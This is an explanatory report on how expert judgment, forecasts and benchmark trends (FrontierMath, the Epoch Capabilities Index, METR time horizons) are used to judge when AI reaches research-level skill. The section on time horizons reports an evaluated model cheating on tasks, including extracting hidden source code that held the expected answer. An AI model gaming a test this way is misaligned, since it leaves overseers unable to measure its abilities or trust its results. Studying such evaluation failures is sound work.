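# Expert judgment and benchmark scores as evidence that AI has reached a research-level skill

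## What it means to say that AI has reached a research-level skill

To decide whether artificial intelligence (AI) can do research-level work in mathematics, programming or science, companies, governments and researchers rely on the judgment of people who do such work and on rising scores on standard tests. Both kinds of evidence can become outdated quickly. In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, gave 3:1 odds that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers as good as the best few of 2025, on its own and at a cost comparable to a human expert's. Those odds make sense only for someone at least 75% sure of winning, but within a year Litt expected to lose, as he explains in his statement in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*.

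The phrase "AI can do research mathematics" covers several claims, and good evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

### Skills, people and thresholds

A *frontier skill* is the ability to do work that practising researchers in a field would judge to be at their own level, whatever a test may show. Small changes in how a skill is defined can move forecasts by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a large survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work. Definitions do not explain all the disagreement, though. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training still reach very different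 conclusions from the same data.

A *domain expert* is a person who does research or skilled work in the field under test, such as a mathematician or a virologist. A *superforecaster* is a generalist with a measured record of accurate probability forecasts, who may know nothing about that field. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the organisers invited both superforecasters who had done well in geopolitical tournaments and experts from molecular biology laboratories and biosecurity think tanks. According to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, subject specialists often forecast badly even in their own area, and skill at forecasting one subject does not always carry over to another.

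A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability at which a developer or regulator must act, usually by adding safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes one threshold from the 2025 policy of the AI company Anthropic, the point at which a model could do the whole job of a junior researcher who works remotely for the company. This threshold describes a frontier skill and does not translate directly into a test score. Much of the testing companies do before a release aims for a *rule-out*, a finding that the model is clearly below a threshold.

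### Benchmarks, trajectories and saturation

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI systems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies and governments base decisions about releasing models partly on benchmarks, although these tests vary widely in quality and their conditions differ from real use.

FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred unpublished problems that the research group Epoch AI launched in November 2024, is a good example. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson explained in *FrontierMath* (2024) that the problems typically take a specialist hours or days. Each answer is an exact number or mathematical object that a script can check, and a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. None of the six leading models they tried solved more than 2% of the problems.

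A *benchmark trajectory* is the path of the best score over time, together with its extrapolation. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the best score on FrontierMath reached 24% by the end of 2024 and 40.7% by the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that by June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on the main set and 88% on a harder fourth tier. Epoch AI had revised that tier in the meantime. Such revisions are common, so a long trajectory seldom comes from a single version of a benchmark.

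*Saturation* is the point at which the best systems score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turn this into a number. They take the best score on a benchmark, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and compare the gap with the noise to expect from a test of n questions:

- R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]
- saturation index = e^(−R²)

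The index runs from 0 to 1, and a high value means that the top scores are too close to tell apart. For a benchmark with 400 questions, a best score of 90% and a fifth-best score of 86%, R is 0.39 and the index is 0.86, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high. They found high or very high values for 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks.

That count depends heavily on the formula's use of √n where ordinary sampling theory would use n, which is meant to stop very large tests from dominating the results. With n, the index in the same example falls to 0.05. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change across their whole sample, the ranking of benchmarks barely moved, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. The index is therefore fairly reliable for judging which benchmarks have worn out more than others, but not for counting how many have worn out.

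Saturation also doesn't show whether models have mastered the task. If the test is a valid measure of the skill, many models scoring near the ceiling may well mean mastery. But scores can also cluster there because the test is too small or too narrow to detect the remaining differences. A high score alone is not saturation. When Fable 5 reached 88% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was at about 75%, so the test could still distinguish between them.

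### A score, an achievement and a present ability

Someone who calls AI "nearly there" may be predicting its score on a test, predicting when a real achievement will occur, or judging what a particular model can do now. A person can be good at one of these and bad at another.

Respondents to the survey that Epoch AI analysed forecast benchmark scores well but events poorly. The website AI Digest asked 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, to predict the state of the field at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, within a point of the result. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical and biological risk to "high", which it did.

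Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, mathematics' best-known prize, has nearly the opposite record. In *Embracing change and resetting expectations*, Tao (2023) predicted that the AI of 2026, combined with proof checkers and other tools, would be a "trustworthy co-author in mathematical research". By March 2026 he was calling current models "ready for primetime", so by his own judgment the forecast held up. But he underestimated how quickly AI would improve on the FrontierMath benchmark. Wolf (2025) quotes his prediction that its harder problems would "resist AIs for several years", and they did so for about nineteen months.

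A sound judgment of today's models can still mislead about when later ones will succeed. In July 2025, after an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was now clearly on the horizon. "Obviously not," he answered, in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Litt noted that contestants spend about an hour and a half on a problem while research takes months or years, and that the models of the day still struggled with long plans and consistency. He added that some of these obstacles might soon be overcome. A proof of the hypothesis made with AI came sixteen months later. In the following year's statement, Litt wrote that he had been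 poorly calibrated about existing models as well as future ones.

### What experts contribute

Experts appear in this evidence in four different roles, and a good record in one says little about the others.

Forecasting dates is the role that gets the most attention, and probably the one where research experience helps least. When Epoch AI interviewed four mathematicians about the automation of their field, Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist, reasoned that AI would overtake human researchers in one to a hundred years, and settled on "about ten years or so". Tao thought unassisted AI research very unlikely within three to four years. Both relied on little more than a general sense of the subject.

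Experts also test models on problems they know well. In September 2024 Tao compared working with an OpenAI model to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". Nicholson (2026), in *Terence Tao*, sets that remark beside his "primetime" verdict eighteen months later. The article ran on OpenAI's forum, and OpenAI had an interest in the comparison, but the judgments are Tao's and are based on his use of the models.

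A third job is writing test questions. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems for FrontierMath, and others reviewed them. A second review of a random sample still found errors in about one problem in twenty.

Finally, experts grade finished work. In August 2026 Anthropic published a paper on the distribution of primes by an unreleased version of its model Claude. Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* reports that James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, judged that the paper seemed to supply the "new real idea" the problem had needed. Litt has two of these roles in his bet, since he made the forecast and will also decide whether the AI's papers are good enough.

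Expert judgment and benchmark scores are therefore not entirely separate kinds of evidence. A FrontierMath score largely reflects the judgment of several dozen mathematicians about what is hard and what counts as an answer, which a script then applies. Experts also set the standard in biology, where one prominent test compares models with teams of virologists. Scores also have to be interpreted. Epoch AI, for instance, cautions that a high score on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, does not show that AI can automate the real work, because the test uses tidy tasks with quick feedback.

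The remaining difference is when experts make their judgments. For a benchmark, they set the standard in advance and can then apply it to every model with little extra work. When they grade finished work, they can respond to something nobody anticipated, but they work slowly and may disagree. Some newer tests blur this difference. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* consists of research problems that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, so a model that solves one has also produced a new result, though mathematicians still have to judge whether it matters.

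### How to mark a forecast

A forecast of a quantity usually consists of a median and a range. The median is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. A group's *median forecast* is the middle one when the members' answers are sorted. A *90% interval* is a range that the forecaster thinks has a 90% chance of containing the outcome. The share of outcomes that fall inside such intervals is their *coverage*, which should be about 90% over many questions. Coverage of 60% means the forecaster was overconfident, and coverage of 100% may only mean that the intervals were too wide to be useful.

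One example is Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a play-money prediction market on the benchmark's hardest tier. In spring 2026, among the score bands on offer, its traders put a 30% probability on a result between 60% and 70% and 4% on 90% or more. If the probability is spread evenly within each band, the median is about 68% and the 90% interval runs from about 41% to 89%. Fable 5 scored 88% in June, just inside that interval, with half the year left.

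The *Brier score* is the usual way to score forecasts of events that either happen or do not. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For example, two of the AI Digest survey's median forecasts were for OpenAI's chemical and biological risk rating and its cybersecurity rating, both of which rose.

- Forecast 30%, event happens: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49
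- Forecast 60%, event happens: (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16

Lower Brier scores are better: a perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. A third median forecast, 65% on a rise in the rating for model autonomy, scores 0.12, which brings the average to 0.26. The group that came within a point on FrontierMath therefore did no better on these ratings than someone who always answers 50%, though three questions are far too few to rank anyone. *Foresight Arena* (2026) gives averages of 0.096 for superforecasters and about 0.121 for the general public on one large set of questions, but Brier scores from different sets do not compare well because some questions are much easier than others.

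### Early calls, late calls and lead time

The Brier score treats errors in both directions alike, but people making safety decisions must distinguish between them. An *early call* declares that a skill has arrived before it has, and a *late call* declares this only after the skill has arrived. Forecasts can err in the same two directions.

Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI in biology. Most of the 46 experts and 22 superforecasters in a Forecasting Research Institute survey expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters what percentage of novices with AI would complete three core laboratory tasks in an *uplift trial*, a randomised experiment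 that compares people's performance with and without AI help. The median forecast was 27%, and the trial found 5%.

When a threshold depends on judging whether AI has reached a research-level skill, a late judgment affects different people than an early one. If the judgment comes too late, a developer releases a model with safeguards suited to a weaker one, and the public bears the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists on that test. A judgment that comes too early delays the developer's product and deprives legitimate researchers of a useful tool. If this happens often enough, people also learn to ignore the next warning.

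*Lead time* is the interval between a warning and the arrival of the skill it warns of. A threshold works only if that interval is longer than the time it takes to put safeguards in place, but it can be zero or negative. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that a test built to learn whether models could match experts showed that they had begun to surpass them a year earlier. There was little more warning in mathematics. In August 2026, about three months before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, Scientific American could fairly describe it as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". Sarma and colleagues conclude that yearly assessments will be too slow if progress continues at the faster end of current forecasts, and recommend following several indicators in real time.

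## The case for benchmark trajectories

People who extrapolate benchmark scores believe they can predict when AI will reach a research-level skill well before it does. They argue that scores are public and repeatable, that the best scores rise steadily, and that a rule applied the same way every time beats case-by-case judgment. Epoch AI has done much of the work of measuring these trends, as has METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests how much AI systems can do on their own.

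Repeating a test on a new model is fairly quick. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a full evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. The AI system makes six independent attempts at each of more than a hundred software tasks, and reviewers check any run that looks like cheating. METR also publishes its analysis code and raw data, so a sceptic can redo the calculation.

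There is also some reason to expect scores to rise steadily. Sarma and colleagues argue that growth in computing power follows from the economics of hardware, and that scaling laws, the measured relations between a model's performance and the resources used to train it, have held with some regularity. If the inputs grow steadily, ability may too. They are less confident about forecasts based on these trends, because few have reached their target dates and leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

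### What research on prediction supports

The idea that consistent rules beat judgment comes from psychology. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which clinicians and simple formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a student would pass a course or a parolee would reoffend. The formulas did at least as well in all but one study.

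William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%, with the rest roughly tied. Experienced clinicians did no better relative to the formulas, and clinicians did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person.

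Much of the advantage seems to come from consistency alone. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted a simple formula to the diagnoses that each of 29 clinicians had made from test results. The formula was usually more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It used no information that the clinician lacked, but it always produced the same diagnosis from the same test results.

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is closer to forecasting AI. Tetlock, a psychologist, collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. He compared them with crude rules, such as assuming the latest trend would continue, and found no subject on which the experts clearly beat those rules.

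These results carry over to AI only in part. A formula for predicting parole violations is based on many past cases with known outcomes, and the next parolee comes from much the same population. AI has a single history, in which the methods of building models keep changing. Clinicians and formulas were also predicting the outcome that people cared about, whereas extending a trend in benchmark scores only predicts another score. Extrapolation still compared well with Tetlock's experts on one-off events in a changing world, but governments and economies mostly change slowly over a few years, which favours rules that assume the future will resemble the recent past.

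Meehl himself described the main exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a man will go to the cinema tonight, and then someone learns that he has broken his leg. Anyone sensible would overrule the formula. But Meehl worried that people see such exceptions too often and overrule good formulas. In AI, a new training method could be a real exception of this kind, because it could matter a great deal without being reflected in past scores.

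### From a percentage to a straight line

Extending a benchmark score in a straight line soon gives impossible results. A score that rises from 40% to 70% in one year would reach 130% two years later. Forecasters therefore assume that scores follow an S-curve. A benchmark contains tasks of varying difficulty, and a weak model solves only a few of the easiest. As models improve, they reach the range of difficulty where most tasks lie, and the score climbs quickly. The rise slows again when only the hardest tasks are left.

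Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write this curve as

- score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α describes how steeply the score climbs. If C equals D, the model scores 50%. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a large α, so its score rises quickly once models reach that level.

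The *logit* turns the curve back into a straight line. For a score p, written as a fraction,

- logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

If a benchmark score follows an S-curve as capability rises, then logit(score) = α(C − D), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets the steepness of the curve. The logit is the logarithm of the odds of solving a task, meaning successes divided by failures. If capability rises by the same amount each month, the logit rises in a straight line, which a forecaster can extend and convert back to a percentage.

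On this scale a rise from 2% to 4% is a big step, because it slightly more than doubles the odds, from 2:98 to 4:96, and adds 0.71 to the logit. The same step takes a model from 10% to about 18.5%, from 50% to 67%, or from 96% to 98%. Someone watching the raw percentages would see almost no change at the bottom of the curve and might conclude that the benchmark was out of reach, even while models were improving as fast as they ever would.

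The method depends on a few assumptions that can fail. A four-option multiple-choice test has a floor of about 25%, the score expected from guessing. Errors in the answer key can put the ceiling below 100%. The logit also magnifies small differences near either end of the scale, so a few questions can noticeably change a forecast.

### Two forecasts for FrontierMath

The FrontierMath scores show how this works in practice. A forecaster at the end of 2025 who wanted to know the score for September 2026, nine months later, could have drawn a line through the best scores of December 2024 and December 2025, 24% and 40.7%:

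- logit(0.24) = ln(0.24 ÷ 0.76) = −1.153
- logit(0.407) = ln(0.407 ÷ 0.593) = −0.376
- rise: 0.777 in twelve months, or 0.0647 a month
- September 2026: −0.376 + 9 × 0.0647 = 0.21, which converts back to 55%

Another forecaster might have started a month earlier, from the 2% that the best models scored at the benchmark's launch:

- logit(0.02) = ln(0.02 ÷ 0.98) = −3.892
- rise to December 2025: 3.516 in thirteen months, or 0.2705 a month
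- September 2026: −0.376 + 9 × 0.2705 = 2.06, which converts back to 89%

The reported score for September 2026 was 94%. Some of the rise may be due to Epoch AI's revision of the benchmark in June, but the revision does not explain the 34-point gap between the two forecasts. They use the same benchmark, formula and final data point, and differ only in whether the line starts in November or December 2024.

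The gap is even larger when it is put in terms of time, which matters most for a warning.

| Start of the line | Rise per month (logits) | Forecast for September 2026 | Date at which the line reaches 94% |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024, 24% | 0.065 | 55% | around the end of 2029 |
| November 2024, 2% | 0.270 | 89% | around the end of 2026 |

A planner relying on the line from December would have overestimated the time remaining by three years, compared with only about three months for the line from November.

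A longer window doesn't always give a better forecast. Almost four-fifths of the rise between November 2024 and December 2025, measured in logits, happened in the first month. A careful analyst could have excluded that month as a one-off jump and made the worse forecast. The November line came close because it included the jump in the normal pace, and progress in 2026 was faster still. The line's starting point is also uncertain. If the best score in November 2024 had been 1%, a difference of only a few problems, the forecast would have been 93%.

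This weakens the argument from Meehl and Grove, whose formulas were fixed before anyone applied them to new cases. An extrapolation becomes a fixed rule only once someone has chosen the starting date, the curve and the version of the benchmark, and a forecaster who makes those choices after looking at the data is relying on judgment again. Publishing the choices beforehand would solve most of that problem, but forecasters would still need a basis for choosing the starting date.

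### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

The trend on a single benchmark also ends once the benchmark saturates, which usually happens after one to three years, according to Epoch AI's guide to interpreting its capabilities index. Ho and colleagues, at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, tried to solve this by combining many benchmarks, so that harder tests still measure progress after easier ones saturate.

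They fitted the S-curve formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores. Models that have taken several benchmarks make it possible to compare the benchmarks' difficulties. Suppose one model scores 50% on a hard benchmark and 88% on an easier one with a slope of 1. The model's capability then equals the hard benchmark's difficulty, and the easier benchmark lies about two units lower, since logit(0.88) is about 2. A weaker model that scores 50% on the easier benchmark is therefore about two units behind the first model, even if it has never attempted the hard one or would score close to zero on it.

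The units are arbitrary, and adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would not change the predicted scores. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 of 2.09 and GPT-5 of 2.65.

Ho and colleagues calculated capability without using release dates. When they plotted the leading models against time, capability had risen in roughly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. This is better evidence of steady progress than a smooth curve on one benchmark, because the method does not force the line to be straight.

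The drawback is that a single number represents every kind of ability. Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, than their overall capability predicted, and lower on GeoBench, which uses images. An average could therefore mislead a forecaster interested in one skill, such as virology or proving theorems. Ho and colleagues also think their method probably overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all scores on them are still close to zero, where the S-curve is flat and gives little information about where the steep part begins.

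Epoch AI keeps a running version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which learn in training to work through a problem at length before answering. Before then, the best score rose by 6 points a year.

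Epoch AI fitted that line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release, the last of which came out in June 2026, so later scores are a fair test of it. In September, Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra had set a new record. The newsletter's 11 November issue listed scores of 169 for GPT-6 Astra and 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

| Record-setting model | Date | ECI | Epoch AI's line |
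|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | about 165.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | about 168 |

The line stayed close to the record for a while and then fell below it. No new model beat Fable 5 over the summer, and by mid-August the record was two points below the line. By November it was six points above. At 14 points a year, that means the index reached 174 about five months early. The result was only just inside Epoch AI's 90% interval for that week, which ran from 164.5 to 174.1. An error of five months is much smaller than the error at either extreme of the FrontierMath example, although Epoch AI's forecast covered a far shorter period.

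A high rank on the index does not show whether a model can do a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the top two on the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Measuring ability by the length of a task

To get around saturation, METR replaces the percentage score with a measure that has no upper limit, the *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI system has a given chance of success. The best-known version uses a 50% chance.

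METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates instead. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks and fits another S-curve, this time linking the chance of success to the length of the task:

- chance of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. If β is 1, the formula simplifies to h ÷ (h + t), so a system with a two-hour horizon would succeed on a third of four-hour tasks and four-fifths of half-hour ones.

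A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the system works, since it usually finishes much faster. The system's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who need longer than a regular employee would. The tasks are mostly self-contained programming problems that a computer can mark, so they are tidier than most real work.

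In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's figures from October 2026, gives a newer estimate of the doubling time, 129 days for models since 2023 (95% confidence interval 104 to 158). The older rate multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year and the newer one by about 7. Ho and colleagues arrive at a similar figure from their combined scale, on which a gain of 0.55 units corresponds to a horizon 7.6 times as long. Their figure is not fully independent support for METR's, because they used METR's horizons to convert one scale into the other.

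Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a time horizon of about 12 hours. There is no reliable value for the strongest models since then because, although a time horizon has no upper limit in theory, the available tasks limit how high a value can be measured. METR (2026) explained in a February progress report that it needed longer tasks because most of those in its original calculation took people eight hours or less. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable even with a larger set of tasks.

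Cheating has become a further problem. In June METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts such runs:

- as failures, METR's usual rule: 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40)
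- left out: 71 hours (13 to 11,400)
- as successes: more than 270 hours

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It still had to judge whether the model might be able to automate AI research, and it concluded that the model could not do so fully, partly because OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend gave no sign of a model far ahead of its rivals. When one measurement fails, the trend can still indicate what would be surprising, but it offers little protection against a model that does depart from the trend.

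### When the trend breaks

Critics object that extrapolating a trend cannot predict a break in it, and the history of the ECI supports them. Its slope more than doubled when reasoning models arrived. Extending the older trend, about 6 points a year, from September 2024 to November 2026 gives roughly 146, which is 28 points below the actual record. That error equals two years of progress at the newer pace. The 90% interval around the older trend would have been little help, because such intervals account for scatter around the line and uncertainty about its slope, but not for a break in the trend.

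A published trend can reveal a break soon after it happens. On the index's current values, o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, high but still inside the older line's 90% interval. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 that December, when the top of the interval was about 139. One model outside the interval could have been a fluke, but it was a good reason to re-examine the trend, and it came within three months of the change. The exact date of the break is less clear. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, using data that went further back, put it in April 2024, with the rate of improvement rising from about 8 to about 15 points a year.

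Progress can also fall below its earlier trend. Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data fitted a slowdown at least as well as continued doubling. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and found that its *inflection point*, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. The curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

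That comparison favours the S-curve unfairly, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They chose their curve to minimise errors in hours, which makes the few longest horizons count most. METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for a one-minute horizon and a one-hour horizon. Ge and colleagues then judged both curves by errors in hours. They also tested each curve on the data used to fit it. They presented their work as a plausible alternative to METR's forecast, not a rigorous forecast.

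The simple S-curve proved too low almost immediately. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its final height at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection date with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve passing close to it must level off below about four and a half hours. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released four days before the date on the paper, reached about 12 hours. METR's estimates are imprecise for tasks that long, but the gap is large. The exponential forecasts were also too low. Starting from GPT-5, a doubling every seven months gives about four hours for February 2026, and a doubling every 129 days gives about six.

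Ge and colleagues also offered a model in which overall ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. They proved that a product of several such curves, spaced out in time, can look exponential while new curves keep arriving, and levels off after the last. If this model is right, the steady trend comes from a series of separate breakthroughs, and extending it assumes that another will come. They put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026 and expected their forecast to fall below METR's from about July.

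METR's own measure cannot test that prediction because it has no reliable values for the newest models. The ECI can test it roughly. The record ECI score rose by more than 11 points between June and November 2026, about twice the usual pace, so the slowdown had not appeared by then. Five months is a short window, though, and the FrontierMath example shows how much a short window can mislead. A slowdown could still come later, and past scores are a poor guide to when. METR likewise explains that it does not fit S-curves to its own data because, until growth begins to slow, tiny changes in the data can move the predicted ceiling enormously.

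## The case for expert judgment and for grading finished work

A trend in benchmark scores can only predict future scores, even if the trend holds well. People who give more weight to expert judgment argue that benchmarks cover the parts of research that are easy to grade, and that only practitioners can assess the rest. They add that an AI system, unlike a person, can get much better at the tested parts while hardly improving at the others.

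### What a test leaves out

Designers of automatically graded benchmarks choose tasks with answers that a program can check. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, gives the example of a benchmark for using software tools that may count only how often the model's calls to a tool succeed. This is easy to record but doesn't show whether the model picked a sensible tool. Psychologists call this a question of *content validity*, or how much of a skill the test covers.

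Much of research has no answer key. In a January 2026 interview with Epoch AI, Daniel Litt said that a lot of the most important mathematics consists of making conjectures, and that he had not yet seen a model pose a good new question or make an interesting new definition. Mathematicians also rely on technique that they find hard to put into words. They get a feel for how a new kind of object behaves by playing with it and working through examples. Litt can tell his students how to think about an object, but they still have to build the intuition themselves. He values understanding, and regards a theorem mainly as evidence that someone has understood something.

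Practitioners also notice errors that other readers would miss. In September and October 2025, Litt counted 12 or 13 new preprints in his field that mentioned the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, in the title or abstract. All but one were nonsense, and their style convinced him that language models had written them. He used to dismiss such papers in about ten seconds, but these took him minutes. In the worst case, the introduction was so reasonable that he had to read to the middle of the paper to find the nonsense.

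### Litt's argument about what scores measure

Exams work for people because someone who does well on the tested part of a skill is usually good at the rest. Litt argues that this link is much weaker in language models, because they can draw on far more knowledge than any person.

A mathematician working on a hard problem usually lacks some of the knowledge needed to solve it. They have to realise that a certain intermediate result might be true and would help, then prove it or find it, which takes a lot of reasoning. A model trained on the literature may have already learned the result, so it can reach the same answer with much less reasoning. Litt thinks a person who matched the models' scores on FrontierMath would probably be a very successful researcher, which the models of the time were not.

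A little arithmetic shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a solver knows the key fact with probability k, and otherwise works it out with probability r. Then

- chance of solving the problem = k + (1 − k)r

The values below are invented for illustration. On an unsolved problem nobody knows the key fact, so k is zero.

| Solver | k | r | Score on the test | Chance on an unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
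| Person | 0.10 | 0.50 | 55% | 50% |
| Model | 0.50 | 0.10 | 55% | 10% |
| Later model that knows more | 0.80 | 0.10 | 82% | 10% |

The person and the first model have the same score but very different prospects in research. The later model gains 27 points without reasoning any better.

Litt doubts that question-writers can easily avoid this. They are busy, so they tend to write problems they already know how to solve with existing techniques. If they write outside their own field, they may produce a problem that is hard for them but easy for a specialist. One FrontierMath contributor did better by setting himself a two-week research project and basing a problem on what he found, but that is a lot to ask of every contributor.

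Some evidence supports Litt. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's work on benchmarks, told him that each FrontierMath problem has ratings for the background knowledge, careful working and creativity it needs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did worse on problems that needed more background or more working, but its results were unrelated to the creativity rating. GPT-5 and other models showed the same pattern. One would expect this if the models had already learned the results that a person would have had to invent, but also if contributors were poor judges of creativity or if the models were creative enough for all the problems.

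Litt has also given the best reply to his own argument. When Burnham asked whether models lacked good ideas or only the ability to work for months, Litt admitted that he had been saying both. He said that a new technique may be a hundred old ones put together, and that time is at least one of the things needed to do this. He later allowed that shallow generalisation might be enough for research if carried on for long enough. For example, the weaker reasoner in the table has a 10% chance of finding a missing step on each attempt. Over twenty independent attempts, it has an 88% chance of finding the step at least once, and a proof checker can pick out the attempt that worked.

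Litt has also pointed out that it is hard to say whether a solved problem represents "8 hours of labor or the one-sentence main idea". Someone who already knows the main idea may finish in minutes. METR's time horizon rates tasks by how long they take people, so it has the same weakness as a FrontierMath score. But if persistence can replace insight, it would be a mistake to expect a long wait for AI to reach research-level skill, even if Litt is right about what the scores measure.

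### Construct validity and the defects of tests

A test has *construct validity* if it measures what it is meant to measure. Reasoning is a construct because, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, nobody can measure it directly the way they can measure a person's height. Researchers look for indirect evidence instead. Two tests of reasoning should rank models in much the same order, and each should agree less closely with a test of something else.

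In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 56 benchmarks across 53 models and found that reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as closely as they agreed with one another. They then tried to predict which questions each model would get right, using either one ability score per model or a separate score for each of two benchmarks. They measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test, separate scores improved the prediction by only 0.011. The method can detect a real difference, since the improvement was 0.062 when they compared tests of whether models refuse harmful requests with tests of whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones.

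This fits Litt's suspicion that a reasoning score is largely a knowledge score, but general ability could also raise both scores, and Desai and colleagues did not separate it out. In Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), Burnham suggests another explanation, that companies may work on many subjects before each release, so unrelated skills improve together. Desai and colleagues also used only tests with a single question and reply, which are very different from months of research.

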